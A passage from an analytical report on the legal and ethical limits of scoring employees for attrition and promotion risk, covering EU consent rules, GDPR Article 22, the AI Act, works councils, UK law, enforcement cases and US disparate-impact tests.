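If Dana withdraws her consent, her employer must stop using her data for the score and delete any data it has no other lawful reason to keep. It would keep her salary record, because it needs that for payroll.

The model would stay too, because deleting Dana's record from the training file does not change the weights the software has already calculated from it. Training the model again without her would change little. Her manager may also have seen her score, and a manager "can never un-know that information", as Helen Poitevin of the research firm Gartner told SHRM.

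The employer also cannot keep scoring an employee by changing its legal ground. The EDPB does not allow an organisation to ask for consent and then justify what it did on another ground when the consent turns out to be invalid. An employer misleads employees if it asks their permission as a courtesy but intends to score them even if they refuse.

Former employees can withdraw consent most freely, because they no longer depend on the employer for their pay. Their records are also the most useful for training the model, because they carry the label "resigned". If many of them withdrew, the employer would have few examples of leavers to train it on.

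### What colleagues' consent gives away

Even an employee who can refuse without fear can be exposed by her colleagues' consent. Suppose Dana, a payroll clerk, refuses to have her records analyzed. From the records of those who agreed, the analysts might find that payroll clerks who wait three years for a raise often leave. Dana's manager knows when she last had a raise, so he can apply the finding to her himself, even though the software never calculates a score for her.

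Some data also belongs to more than one person. If a colleague lets the employer analyse his emails, the employer can also analyse the ones Dana sent him.

Each employee has little reason to refuse. Her refusal barely affects the model, while agreeing may bring her a small benefit or at least avoid an awkward conversation. Every employee could therefore consent individually to a system that most of them would have voted against.

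### When refusing looks like a plan to leave

A manager can also learn something from a refusal. Suppose five employees have attrition scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, each can guess her own, and their manager favours people with low scores. He sees the scores of those who agree, and assumes that each person who refuses has the average score of everyone who refuses.

| Scores of those refusing | Manager's estimate for each | Who would look better by agreeing |
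|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30% | 10 and 20 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 40, 50 | 45% | 40 |
| 50 | 50% | Nobody |

If all five refuse, the manager assumes 30 percent for each, so the two with lower scores do better by agreeing. That makes the remaining three look worse, and the next one agrees. Eventually only the employee with the highest score is still refusing, and the manager knows her score too. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens even though nobody threatens the employees and each is free to refuse.

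Real employees are less calculating. Most could not guess their scores, and some would refuse on principle. Decisions about disclosing a disability offer evidence of this. *Does it matter what your reasons are when deciding to disclose* reports why some workers had not told their employer, and many gave several reasons. About 37 percent worried that they might lose their job, but 63 percent felt that others had no right to the information, and 76 percent could manage their condition without telling anyone. An employer that took their silence as a sign of serious trouble would often have been wrong.

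Refusing to be scored could still suggest that an employee plans to leave. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees plan to leave, and 60 of those 100 refuse to be scored. Of the 900 who plan to stay, 90 refuse because they dislike the idea. Then 40 percent of those who refused plan to leave (60 of 150), compared with about 5 percent of those who agreed (40 of 850). A manager who knew only that Dana had refused could put her risk of leaving at 40 percent, close to the three-feature model's estimate of 43 percent.

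Managers have a motive to reason this way. In *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, a focus group study about mental health at work, an HR manager said that as an employer "I want to know everything", so that she could assess the risks. Speaking as an employee, she said she would advise people to say nothing if the condition did not affect their work.

Refusing reveals less if more people do it. If 270 of those planning to stay had refused, only 18 percent of the refusers would be planning to leave. The employer could also leave some scores blank at random. In the original example, hiding a fifth of the scores of those who agreed would leave 320 blanks in total, about 21 percent of them for people who plan to leave. Random blanking works only if managers never see the list of who refused.

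Withdrawing consent can reveal more than refusing it at the start. If Dana agrees in January and changes her mind in October, her manager may well wonder what has happened since. What a manager infers from a refusal also depends on what the flags are for. If flagged employees get bonuses, the people who expect high scores will agree, and a manager may take a refusal to mean that someone is staying and needs no raise.

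Even if an employer promises not to punish anyone for refusing, managers may still draw conclusions about those who refuse. That makes it even harder to meet the Working Party's condition that refusing must have no consequences.

### Legitimate interests

Since consent so rarely works, a private employer in the EU is more likely to rely on legitimate interests, which don't require the employee's agreement. The employer has to pass three tests. Its interest must be legitimate, the use of data must be necessary for that interest, and the employee's interests and rights must not override it. (Public authorities can't use this ground when carrying out their official tasks, so a public hospital may need a different one.)

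The first test is fairly easy to pass. Keeping experienced payroll clerks is a lawful aim, and a department that has just lost a fifth of its staff has a real problem. An employer that scored everyone in case the scores proved useful later would fail the test, because the interest has to exist already.

Necessity is harder to show, because the employer has to use a less intrusive method if one would work as well. At the Chinese spa chain, directing managers to unhappy workers had no clear advantage over picking workers at random, so an employer that only planned to offer friendly conversations could hardly claim that it needed scores. An employer with money for only ten retention bonuses would have a better argument, provided the scores were accurate enough to help it choose who got them.

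The employer should apply the same test to each input by training the model without that input and measuring how much accuracy drops. Data about competing companies made little difference to Liu and Ge's transformer, and few employers could call an input necessary if it added so little.

The third test weighs the employer's interest against how the score could affect the employee. A score that leads to a raise counts less against the employer than one that keeps her off a course. It also matters whether she could reasonably expect her employer to use her data this way. Neither common practice among employers nor a privacy notice is enough on its own to establish that expectation.

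Using health data also requires a separate legal exception. Health data includes data from which somebody could infer an illness, even if the inference is wrong or unintended. An employer that used sickness absence data in its model would therefore have a serious legal problem.

Extra safeguards can help an employer pass the third test, but only if they go beyond what the law requires. The employer could, for instance, let anyone opt out without giving a reason. This benefits employees who dislike being scored, though opting out can reveal their intentions, just as refusing consent can.

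A model that uses pay history to decide who should get an overdue raise has a reasonable chance of passing all three tests, but one that analyses emails to decide who loses training probably does not. The Article 29 Working Party reasoned similarly about entry records. It said an employer may record who enters its server room, to find out who was there if equipment goes missing, but can't justify continuously monitoring entry times if it also uses them to judge employees' performance.

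### The employer's case

Employers reasonably argue that scoring can benefit staff. Without it, raises may go to people who threaten to resign, while an equally unhappy employee who stays quiet gets nothing and leaves. IBM's example of the software engineer who had been promoted too slowly illustrates this argument.

Asking for consent could also make the model less fair. If employees who distrust the company refuse, the model is trained mainly on data from those who trust the company, and may predict badly for the rest. If the distrust is concentrated in one ethnic group, that group could get the least accurate predictions.

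However, an employer can find overdue raises without predicting who will leave. It can search the payroll for everyone who has waited three years for a raise, which would include Dana, and give them all a review.

The benefits also depend on what managers do with the scores. An employer could commit in writing to using the scores only to offer employees something, and record what each flagged employee received.

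### Notice in the United States

American employers often rely on notice instead of consent. A handbook might state that the company may analyse personnel records and computer use. The employee signs a page to confirm receiving it and carries on working. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (2023), a focus group study, describes relying on such "tacit compliance" as the prevalent approach to workplace monitoring.

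In Europe, an employee does not generally consent by leaving a default setting as it is, because the Article 29 Working Party requires an active expression of will. Signing for an employee handbook is an action, but employers can lawfully fire most American employees for no reason, so refusing to sign would be a considerable risk.

Notice has an advantage over a consent form that employees are afraid to refuse, because it doesn't imply that they have a choice. HP's employees would at least have learned from a clear notice that they had scores, though a sentence broad enough to cover any use of the company's data would have told them almost nothing.

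The workers in the focus groups said power dynamics made it hard to withhold consent. They wanted more than a better consent form, and asked for changes to the technology, how employers use it, and the policies around it. The researchers add that "meaningless" consent makes the data less valuable. Focus groups can't show how common these views are, and these technologies were meant to improve wellbeing, not to predict resignations.

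There is little direct evidence on how employees feel about attrition scores. In Lee's experiment, people accepted software that scheduled work more readily than software that evaluated workers, so their views on attrition scores would probably depend on how the scores were used. If surveyed, employees might broadly support using them to offer retention bonuses but show very little support for using them to deny someone a training place.

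### Works councils

A works council is a body that employees elect, with legal rights to be consulted or to agree on workplace matters. In Germany, it can sign a works agreement with the employer about how software may use staff data. This avoids some of the weaknesses of individual consent. The council can refuse without revealing which employees plan to leave, and its decision covers everyone, so one employee's consent can't expose another's data. It can also bargain over details that no single employee could, such as which features the model may use and who may see the scores.

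In *MK v K GmbH* (2024, case C-65/23), the Court of Justice of the European Union set limits on agreements between employers and works councils. A German employer had moved staff data from its old software to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, on its parent company's server in the United States. An agreement with the works council allowed the employer to transfer a short list of items while it tested the system, including names, start dates, places of work and work phone numbers. The agreement also banned the use of Workday to appraise staff during the test.

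The chairman of the works council, himself an employee, sued for compensation. He claimed that the company had also transferred his private contact details, salary, tax number, nationality and marital status. In his view, none of this was necessary, because the company could have tested the software with made-up data.

The German court asked whether a works agreement alone could make such a use of data lawful, and how closely judges should examine the agreement. The CJEU answered that the agreement must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that national courts must be able to review fully whether it does. The court accepted that employers and works councils usually know their workplace well. But it said they must not weaken employees' protection for economic or practical reasons, and that national courts must disregard any terms that break the GDPR.

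In May 2025 Germany's Federal Labour Court decided the claim. According to a CJEU summary, it ruled that transferring data beyond the agreed list was not necessary, and that the employee's loss of control over this data counted as damage. In *Germany*, a law firm's commentary, Fiedler asks whether the court missed a chance to make a landmark ruling. Since the decision concerned data outside the agreement, it gives employers little guidance on how much a works council can approve.

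Under the European ruling, a works council could not make it lawful to use sickness records in attrition scores just by agreeing to it in exchange for a larger bonus fund. This particularly protects minorities, such as employees with chronic conditions, because most of their colleagues are rarely ill and might gladly accept a deal that disadvantages them.

Many workplaces have no works council. The Article 29 Working Party recommends that employers involve a representative sample of staff in drawing up and evaluating monitoring rules. That would let employees object before the system is running, but staff chosen by the employer have no power to refuse the system.

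### Reports on teams instead of people

An employer can also tell managers about groups instead of individuals. Poitevin and George LaRocque, another analyst SHRM interviewed, both favour this. LaRocque argues that a manager who learns of some risk in the team may look at his own management style or the team's chances to develop, instead of watching one person.

Suppose the employer reports the average attrition score of any team with at least ten members. In March, a team of ten has an average of 20 percent. Dana joins in April, nobody else's score changes, and the average rises to 22.1 percent. The manager can multiply 22.1 by 11, subtract the original ten members' total of 200, and get Dana's score of about 43 percent. The minimum group size does not protect her, because the manager can compare the two reports.

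Rounding to the nearest five points would prevent this, since both months would then show 20 percent. The employer also needs to apply the minimum group size to every breakdown. Otherwise, a manager who can filter a team of 40 by sex, job and working hours may be able to single out one part-time payroll clerk. Even a large group gives no protection if nearly everyone in it has a high score.

Reporting sensitive data only for large groups may not protect individual employees. The Article 29 Working Party thought it unlawful for employers to give staff fitness trackers and receive health figures from an outside company, including when those figures were only general. It warned that even an employer with more than a thousand employees could combine the figures with other information and single out people with high blood pressure or obesity.

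Team reports have a drawback for employees as well as managers, because they can't show who should get a retention bonus. Somebody still has to process individual records to produce them. If the employer only wants to know which teams have a problem, it can often count how many people have left each one without scoring anybody.

### Showing employees their scores

If Dana could see her score and the reasons for it, she could correct mistakes in her record, explain that she doesn't plan to leave, or ask to discuss her pay. A manager would also find it harder to act on the score without her knowing.

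Seeing these predictions could also be unpleasant for employees. Someone who learns that people like her usually leave may start to wonder why she is still there. An employee who sees her promotion score might discover that her supervisor rated her potential as low. The retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied kept these ratings from its staff. An employer that shared them would have to be ready to justify them, and some supervisors might rate employees more carefully if they knew they would have to explain their ratings.

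A bolder version would show the score to the employee alone and let her decide whether to share it. She could use it to ask for a raise or ignore it. This comes closest to the film crew's equivalent desk, because an employee who ignores her score is no worse off than before. But if managers began to expect people to share, those who kept their scores private would again seem to have something to hide.

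### Banning some inputs

The simplest protection is to keep certain data out of the model for everyone. Then no employee has to refuse, so nobody can draw conclusions from a refusal. It also protects people who are too busy or too worried to object.

The reasons for sickness absence, the content of messages and contact with a union representative are strong candidates for a ban. So are survey answers that the employer promised to keep confidential. The Article 29 Working Party similarly suggests putting personal files and communications off limits, and would generally stop employers from opening calendar appointments that an employee has marked as private.

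Employers' use of public information needs limits too. The Working Party accepts that an employer may check former employees' LinkedIn profiles to enforce a non-compete clause, if it has no less invasive method and has told them about the checks. A service that monitors every current employee's profile for signs that they may leave covers far more people, most of whom have given the employer no particular reason to check.

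Bans on using certain data have to cover what analysts calculate as well as what they collect. An employer that excludes health data but keeps "number of Mondays absent" is still using data that can reflect employees' health. Someone outside the team that builds the model should therefore check the final list of features, and do so again whenever the model changes.

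## European law on scoring employees

Suppose Dana works in an EU country, and her employer gives her two scores. Her attrition score is 43 percent, above the 30 percent threshold, so the software flags her and her manager decides whether to offer her a retention bonus. Her promotion score is below the shortlist cut-off, so the promotion committee never opens her file.

The GDPR covers both scores, whatever kind of model produced them. The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, may also cover both. It classifies AI systems by their purpose and sets the heaviest duties for high-risk ones, but most of those duties don't apply to workplace systems until December 2027.

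### Before the first score

Scoring employees on how likely they are to leave or be promoted is profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An employer may profile its staff if it tells them and has a legal ground, which will rarely be consent. An employer that kept its scores as secret as HP did would break the GDPR's transparency rules.

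The employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The Article 29 Working Party listed nine criteria for high risk and advised that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. Scoring employees for attrition or promotion meets at least two, because it rates people and because the Working Party counted employees as vulnerable, given their employer's power over them.

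The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. For Dana's attrition score, a serious assessment would state what a manager may do with a flag, how many flagged employees would have stayed anyway, and whether that number differs between groups. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator before starting the processing.

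Employers should ask employees or their representatives for their views "where appropriate", but they don't have to publish the document that justifies the scoring, so the employees being scored may never see it.

### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she still has the right to obtain human intervention, to give her side and to contest the decision.

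Dana's promotion score probably falls under this ban. Nobody looked at her file, so the software alone kept her off the shortlist, and the Working Party gave denying someone an employment opportunity as an example of a significant effect. The employer would struggle to show that its contract with her made the automated decision necessary, since committees have promoted people without software for decades. Google's abandoned promotion model would have had the same problem in the EU, because it would have decided some files without a committee.

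The attrition score is harder to classify because a manager makes the final choice. The most relevant ruling is the Court of Justice's judgment of December 2023 in case C-634/21, about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency would not explain the calculation in detail and argued that only the lender had made a decision.

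The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would have no duty to say. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

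An employer can similarly measure how closely managers' decisions follow the scores. If managers offer bonuses to 95 of every 100 flagged employees and to 2 of every 100 others, the score largely determines who gets one. If the figures are 40 and 15, managers must be using other information. The court set no percentage, so it is unclear where the line falls between these cases. Even a high rate of agreement isn't conclusive, because managers might have picked the same people anyway. The employer could check by asking managers to write down their choices before they see the scores.

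An employer that scores its own staff is safer assuming that the SCHUFA ruling applies. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, whereas Dana's employer both calculates her score and acts on it. One could argue that this puts the employer outside the ruling, because a single organisation is responsible for both steps. But a manager who receives a score from head office may understand it no better than the lender did. An outside company that sells predictions about named employees, as hiQ did, is closer to SCHUFA's position.

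The effect on the employee must also be significant. Missing a place on a course that leads to promotion might qualify. Missing a single bonus is more doubtful, and a friendly conversation almost certainly doesn't qualify. Article 22 therefore protects Dana much better against the promotion score than against the attrition score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. This would weaken the argument about promotion committees. The amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in July 2026 do not include this change.

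### What Dana can ask to see

Dana can ask for a free copy of her personal data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The data includes the scores, because the Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that opinions and assessments about a person can be her personal data. She can also ask who has received the scores and how long the employer will keep them.

If the record of an employee's last raise is wrong, she can require her employer to correct it. Getting a prediction corrected would be much harder. If she was given a 43 percent chance of leaving within a year, even staying the full year would not prove that figure wrong. If the employer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for the scoring, she can object, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

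For automated decisions under Article 22, the employer must also give the employee "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

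The three-feature model behind Dana's attrition score makes this easy:

- If her last raise had been one year ago instead of three, her score would have been 25 percent, and the software would not have flagged her.
- If she lived 10 km closer to work, her score would have been 38 percent, and the software would still have flagged her.

Dana could check these statements against her own record, which she could not easily do with a list of weights. But they would not show how often the model is wrong, or whether it is wrong more often about women.

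A software supplier may object that an explanation would expose its trade secrets. The court ruled that the supplier must then show the disputed information to the regulator or a judge, who decides how much the person being scored may see. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

The biggest gap is that the GDPR guarantees this explanation only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If Dana's manager really makes his own decision, she can get her score and the data behind it, but may have no right to learn how the data produced the score.

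### Promotion scores under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4(b) covers systems for making decisions about promotion, termination and the "terms of work-related relationships". It also covers systems for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

Dana's promotion score is clearly on this list, and adding a human decision-maker would not remove it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as making decisions even if a person formally decides but "significantly relies on the output". *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, identifies material influence on employment decisions as the key issue. The draft also counts omissions,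 including a failure to promote someone. The guidelines are a non-binding consultation draft, but they are the most detailed official reading of point 4(b).

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment or improve one that a person has already completed. The European Commission gives the example of a writing assistant that improves the language of a promotion report after the manager has decided what to recommend. A system that scores employees for promotion doesn't qualify, because the Act never allows this exemption for systems that profile people.

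### Whether an attrition score is high-risk

The Act does not mention retention, and none of the Commission's examples involves an attrition score. If an employer uses its scores only to decide which employees to offer an incentive to stay, whether point 4(b) applies depends on what the incentive is and what data the model uses.

The reference to termination does little to settle whether attrition scores are covered. The Commission describes termination as the employer's decision to end the relationship, whereas an attrition score predicts whether the employee will end it. But an employer that used the scores to choose people for redundancy would clearly be covered.

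Pay offers a stronger argument that these scores are high-risk. The Commission's draft treats pay entitlements as terms of the working relationship, and one of its high-risk examples is a ride-hailing platform whose software gives bonuses to highly rated drivers. A score that decides who gets a permanent raise seems similar. The employer could reply that a one-off retention bonus is a gift that nobody was entitled to, and the draft does exclude everyday management decisions that don't change employees' rights.

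The law's provision on monitoring and evaluation may cover even a score that leads only to a conversation. The Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as "monitor or evaluate", and applies it whether or not pay or hours are affected. It counts punctuality, patterns of interaction with colleagues and "potential adherence to workplace rules (e.g., employee risk profiling)" as behaviour. Although resigning breaks no rule, the last example suggests that predicting what an employee will do can count as evaluating her behaviour.

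The argument against coverage is that Dana's score uses her pay history, her teammates' departures and her address, none of which describes her behaviour at work. That argument would not apply to a model that used her absences or emails. Point 4(b) probably covers a score that influences which individual employees receive money, as well as one based on their conduct. The case for coverage is weakest when a model uses only pay and length of service and its score leads only to a conversation.

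If point 4(b) covers the score, the system is high-risk without exception because it profiles people. But profiling alone doesn't put a system on the high-risk list. A supplier that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A supplier that decides its attrition tool was never on the list has neither duty, so outsiders may be unable to check that decision.

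The Commission's draft also excludes optional training from the terms of employment unless it affects promotion, pay, grade or keeping the job. A manager could therefore use a score to decide who attends an optional course with no such effect, and that use would not make the system high-risk.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on the purpose given to it by its provider, usually the software's maker. If an employer chooses whom to promote using a tool sold for another purpose, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to general chatbots, so a company whose managers ask ChatGPT to rank their staff for promotion could, in principle, become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it.

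It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the simplest models. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some long-established methods from the definition of an AI system, and mention logistic regression. That passage concerns mathematical optimisation, so it may not apply to a model trained on past resignations. If it does, the Act would not cover Dana's score, although it would cover a similar score from boosted trees. The GDPR would apply to both.

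### What employers will have to do, and when

The provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, test its accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer that builds its own model is the provider as well as the user.

An employer that buys the system has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign people with the training and authority to oversee the system. Before using the system, it must inform affected workers and their representatives. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Public employers, such as hospitals, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, which most private employers don't have to do.

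Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, it applies even when a manager makes the final choice, as long as the manager bases it on the system's output. The decision must still have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

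Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. One reason was that the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

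The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. If Dana asked for an explanation under Article 86 today, her employer would have a strong argument that her request was too early.

Besides delaying the rules for high-risk systems, the European Union exempts any system already on the market before December 2027 until its maker changes the design significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same model, so a supplier could launch an attrition tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to new employers for years. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on each year's resignations would count as a significant change. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

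Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the omnibus failed to fix this. Employees have a different reason to be disappointed, because they must wait 16 months longer for protections that may never cover older tools.

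### Checking scores for bias

One part of the omnibus already helps with fairness testing. Employers that want to compare error rates by ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation need data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. The new Article 4a allows both makers and users of AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must limit who has access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. (Sex and age are not in this protected category, so an employer never needed Article 4a to test for those.)

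The conditions also forbid giving other parties access to the data, which could make it difficult to have an outside auditor run the test. Article 4a permits users of AI systems to run the test but doesn't require them to.

EU equality law forbids discrimination in promotion regardless of the AI Act. A woman who suspects that a model underrates women may struggle to prove it, because she can ask for her own score but not everyone else's. In *Danfoss*, a Danish pay case from 1989, the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. A court could apply the same reasoning to an opaque promotion score, but the ruling was about pay.

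Equality bodies will have more access than individual employees. The omnibus lets them obtain documents that companies keep under the AI Act by asking the authority that supervises AI systems. Companies may have few such documents about attrition and promotion tools before the Act's main duties begin.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer can't avoid the ban by adding safeguards or a human reviewer.

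The ban rules out using a system like the one in the WELD study, which tried to use the emotions on employees' faces to predict who would leave. But the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or the rhythm of someone's typing. It doesn't cover software that infers sadness or anger from the words of an email.

That distinction is strange, because an employee can learn as much about a colleague's mood from an angry email as from an angry face, and the email may be far more private. Email analysis could still be high-risk under point 4(b), and an employer would find it hard to justify under the GDPR, but neither law bans it outright.

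### Platform workers and a proposal for everyone else

Couriers and drivers who work through apps have stronger rights than Dana. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 required EU countries to put its rules into national law by 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* describes these rules as the first in the EU to require algorithmic transparency.

The directive bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, and from using personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or to infer an illness. A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. The directive would also give workers' representatives the impact assessment that Dana may never see.

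In December 2025 the European Parliament voted to ask for similar rules for all workers. It wanted employers to inform and consult staff about algorithmic management, and to leave decisions such as dismissals and changes in pay to people. The Parliament can't propose a law itself, so the Commission would have to propose one.

The Commission had begun consulting unions and employers that month on a planned Quality Jobs Act, including on algorithmic management. Its published position is that algorithmic management must be transparent and subject to human oversight, but a policy statement gives Dana no rights. BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, opposes new legislation, arguing that existing laws are enough. That argument is stronger for promotion scores, which the AI Act explicitly mentions, than for attrition scores, which it may or may not cover.

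### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since February 2026, an employer has been able to let software make significant decisions on most legal grounds, without needing one of the old article's three exceptions. The employer must tell the employee about the decision and let her respond, contest it and have a person intervene.

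The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A British employer could therefore use a model to shortlist people for promotion by their sales results, but would face much tighter conditions if the model also used sickness absence.

Under UK law, a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Employers must consider how far profiling shaped the decision, which is similar to the question in SCHUFA. British courts may take that ruling into account but don't have to follow it. If managers at Royal Berkshire use the resignation tool as one piece of information and decide for themselves, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to them, although staff can still ask for their data. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act.

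### Enforcement so far

No European regulator appears to have published a penalty for an attrition or promotion score. The closest case about ordinary employees did not involve a model. In October 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million for collecting private information about employees at a service centre in Nuremberg. Supervisors questioned employees who returned from holiday or sick leave, and recorded symptoms and diagnoses. They also noted family problems and religious beliefs they heard about in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the company combined them with performance assessments to build profiles that it used in decisions about people's jobs.

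Other cases concern delivery platforms. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored riders and gave those with high scores first choice of working hours. The regulator found that the company had not ensured the results were accurate and fair. The same year, it fined Deliveroo €2.5 million over its treatment of riders' data. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million, in a case affecting more than 35,000 riders.

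In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola over automated decisions, including a score from Ola that estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions to close drivers' accounts, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic. It ordered the companies to give the drivers more information. Later that year another Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not fully complying.

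These cases show that regulators and judges will discount a nominal human reviewer and expect a score to be justified. But while a rider notices when an app stops offering her work, an employee whose manager quietly leaves her off a training course may not know that a score was involved, and so may have no reason to complain or ask for her data. Even at H&M, the practice came to light only because a technical error in October 2019 made the notes visible to the whole company for a few hours.

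## United States law on scoring employees

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. In most states, a private employer can score its staff without a specific legal ground and without telling them. The main limits come from discrimination law, a growing set of state and city rules, and a 1970 statute on consumer reports. If Dana worked in America, her protection would depend largely on the state and on how her manager used the score.

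### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Deliberately lowering women's promotion scores would be disparate treatment, meaning worse treatment because of such a trait. The law firm Benesch describes disparate impact as unintentional harm to a protected group from a policy that seems neutral, and gives the example of a prison whose minimum height and weight requirements disadvantaged women.

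The doctrine began with a case about existing employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), black labourers at a power station needed either a high school diploma or passing scores on two tests to move to better-paid departments. Neither test measured the ability to do the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that a disparate impact case usually has three steps. First, the employee has to show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer then has to show that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does, the employee can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

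Since 1978, federal agencies have used a rule of thumb to identify disparate impact. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally treat a result below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of disparate impact. If a company considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men for promotion and promotes 120 of the women and 180 of the men, the rates are 12 and 18 percent, and the ratio is 0.67. The company would have had to promote 144 women to reach 0.8.

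The ratio does not account for chance. With only 50 women and 50 men, the same rates would mean six women and nine men, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. The retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied promoted women at 87 percent of the men's rate. That passes the test, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap among almost 30,000 employees. Under the agencies' guidelines, a gap that passes the test can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant.

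An employer can't always rely on its final promotion figures either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of black candidates for supervisor jobs passed a written test, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the test, because the test had already kept people from reaching the later stages. A promotion score that decides who gets on a shortlist excludes people in the same way. At the retail chain, a shortlist of everyone rated high in potential would have had a ratio of 0.72 and failed the four-fifths test.

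The second step could be difficult for an employer whose model learned from past promotions, because matching earlier committees' decisions doesn't show that the people the model picks do the job better.

### Why the test suits promotion scores better

A promotion is a benefit, so the four-fifths rule compares the groups' promotion rates. An attrition flag may lead to a benefit or a loss, and the rule can give opposite results for the same flags depending on which it is. Suppose a model flags 15 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. If the flag leads to a benefit, group A's rate is half of group B's, which is below the four-fifths threshold. If it leads to a loss, the rule compares the shares who were not flagged, 85 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B. Group B's rate is then about 82 percent of group A's, which is above the threshold.

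| What the flag leads to | Group A receiving the benefit | Group B receiving the benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged employees get a bonus | 15% | 30% | 0.50, against group A |
| Flagged employees lose training | 85% | 70% | 0.82, a pass |

In the second case, members of group B lose training twice as often, yet the employer passes the test.

Comparing selection rates also doesn't show whether a model makes more errors for one group than another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women leave, and the model flags 150 men and 150 women, including 60 of the men who leave and 20 of the women who leave. The ratio of selection rates is 1, but the model has found 60 percent of the men who leave and only 20 percent of the women who leave. It has also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men who stay and 14 percent of the women who stay.

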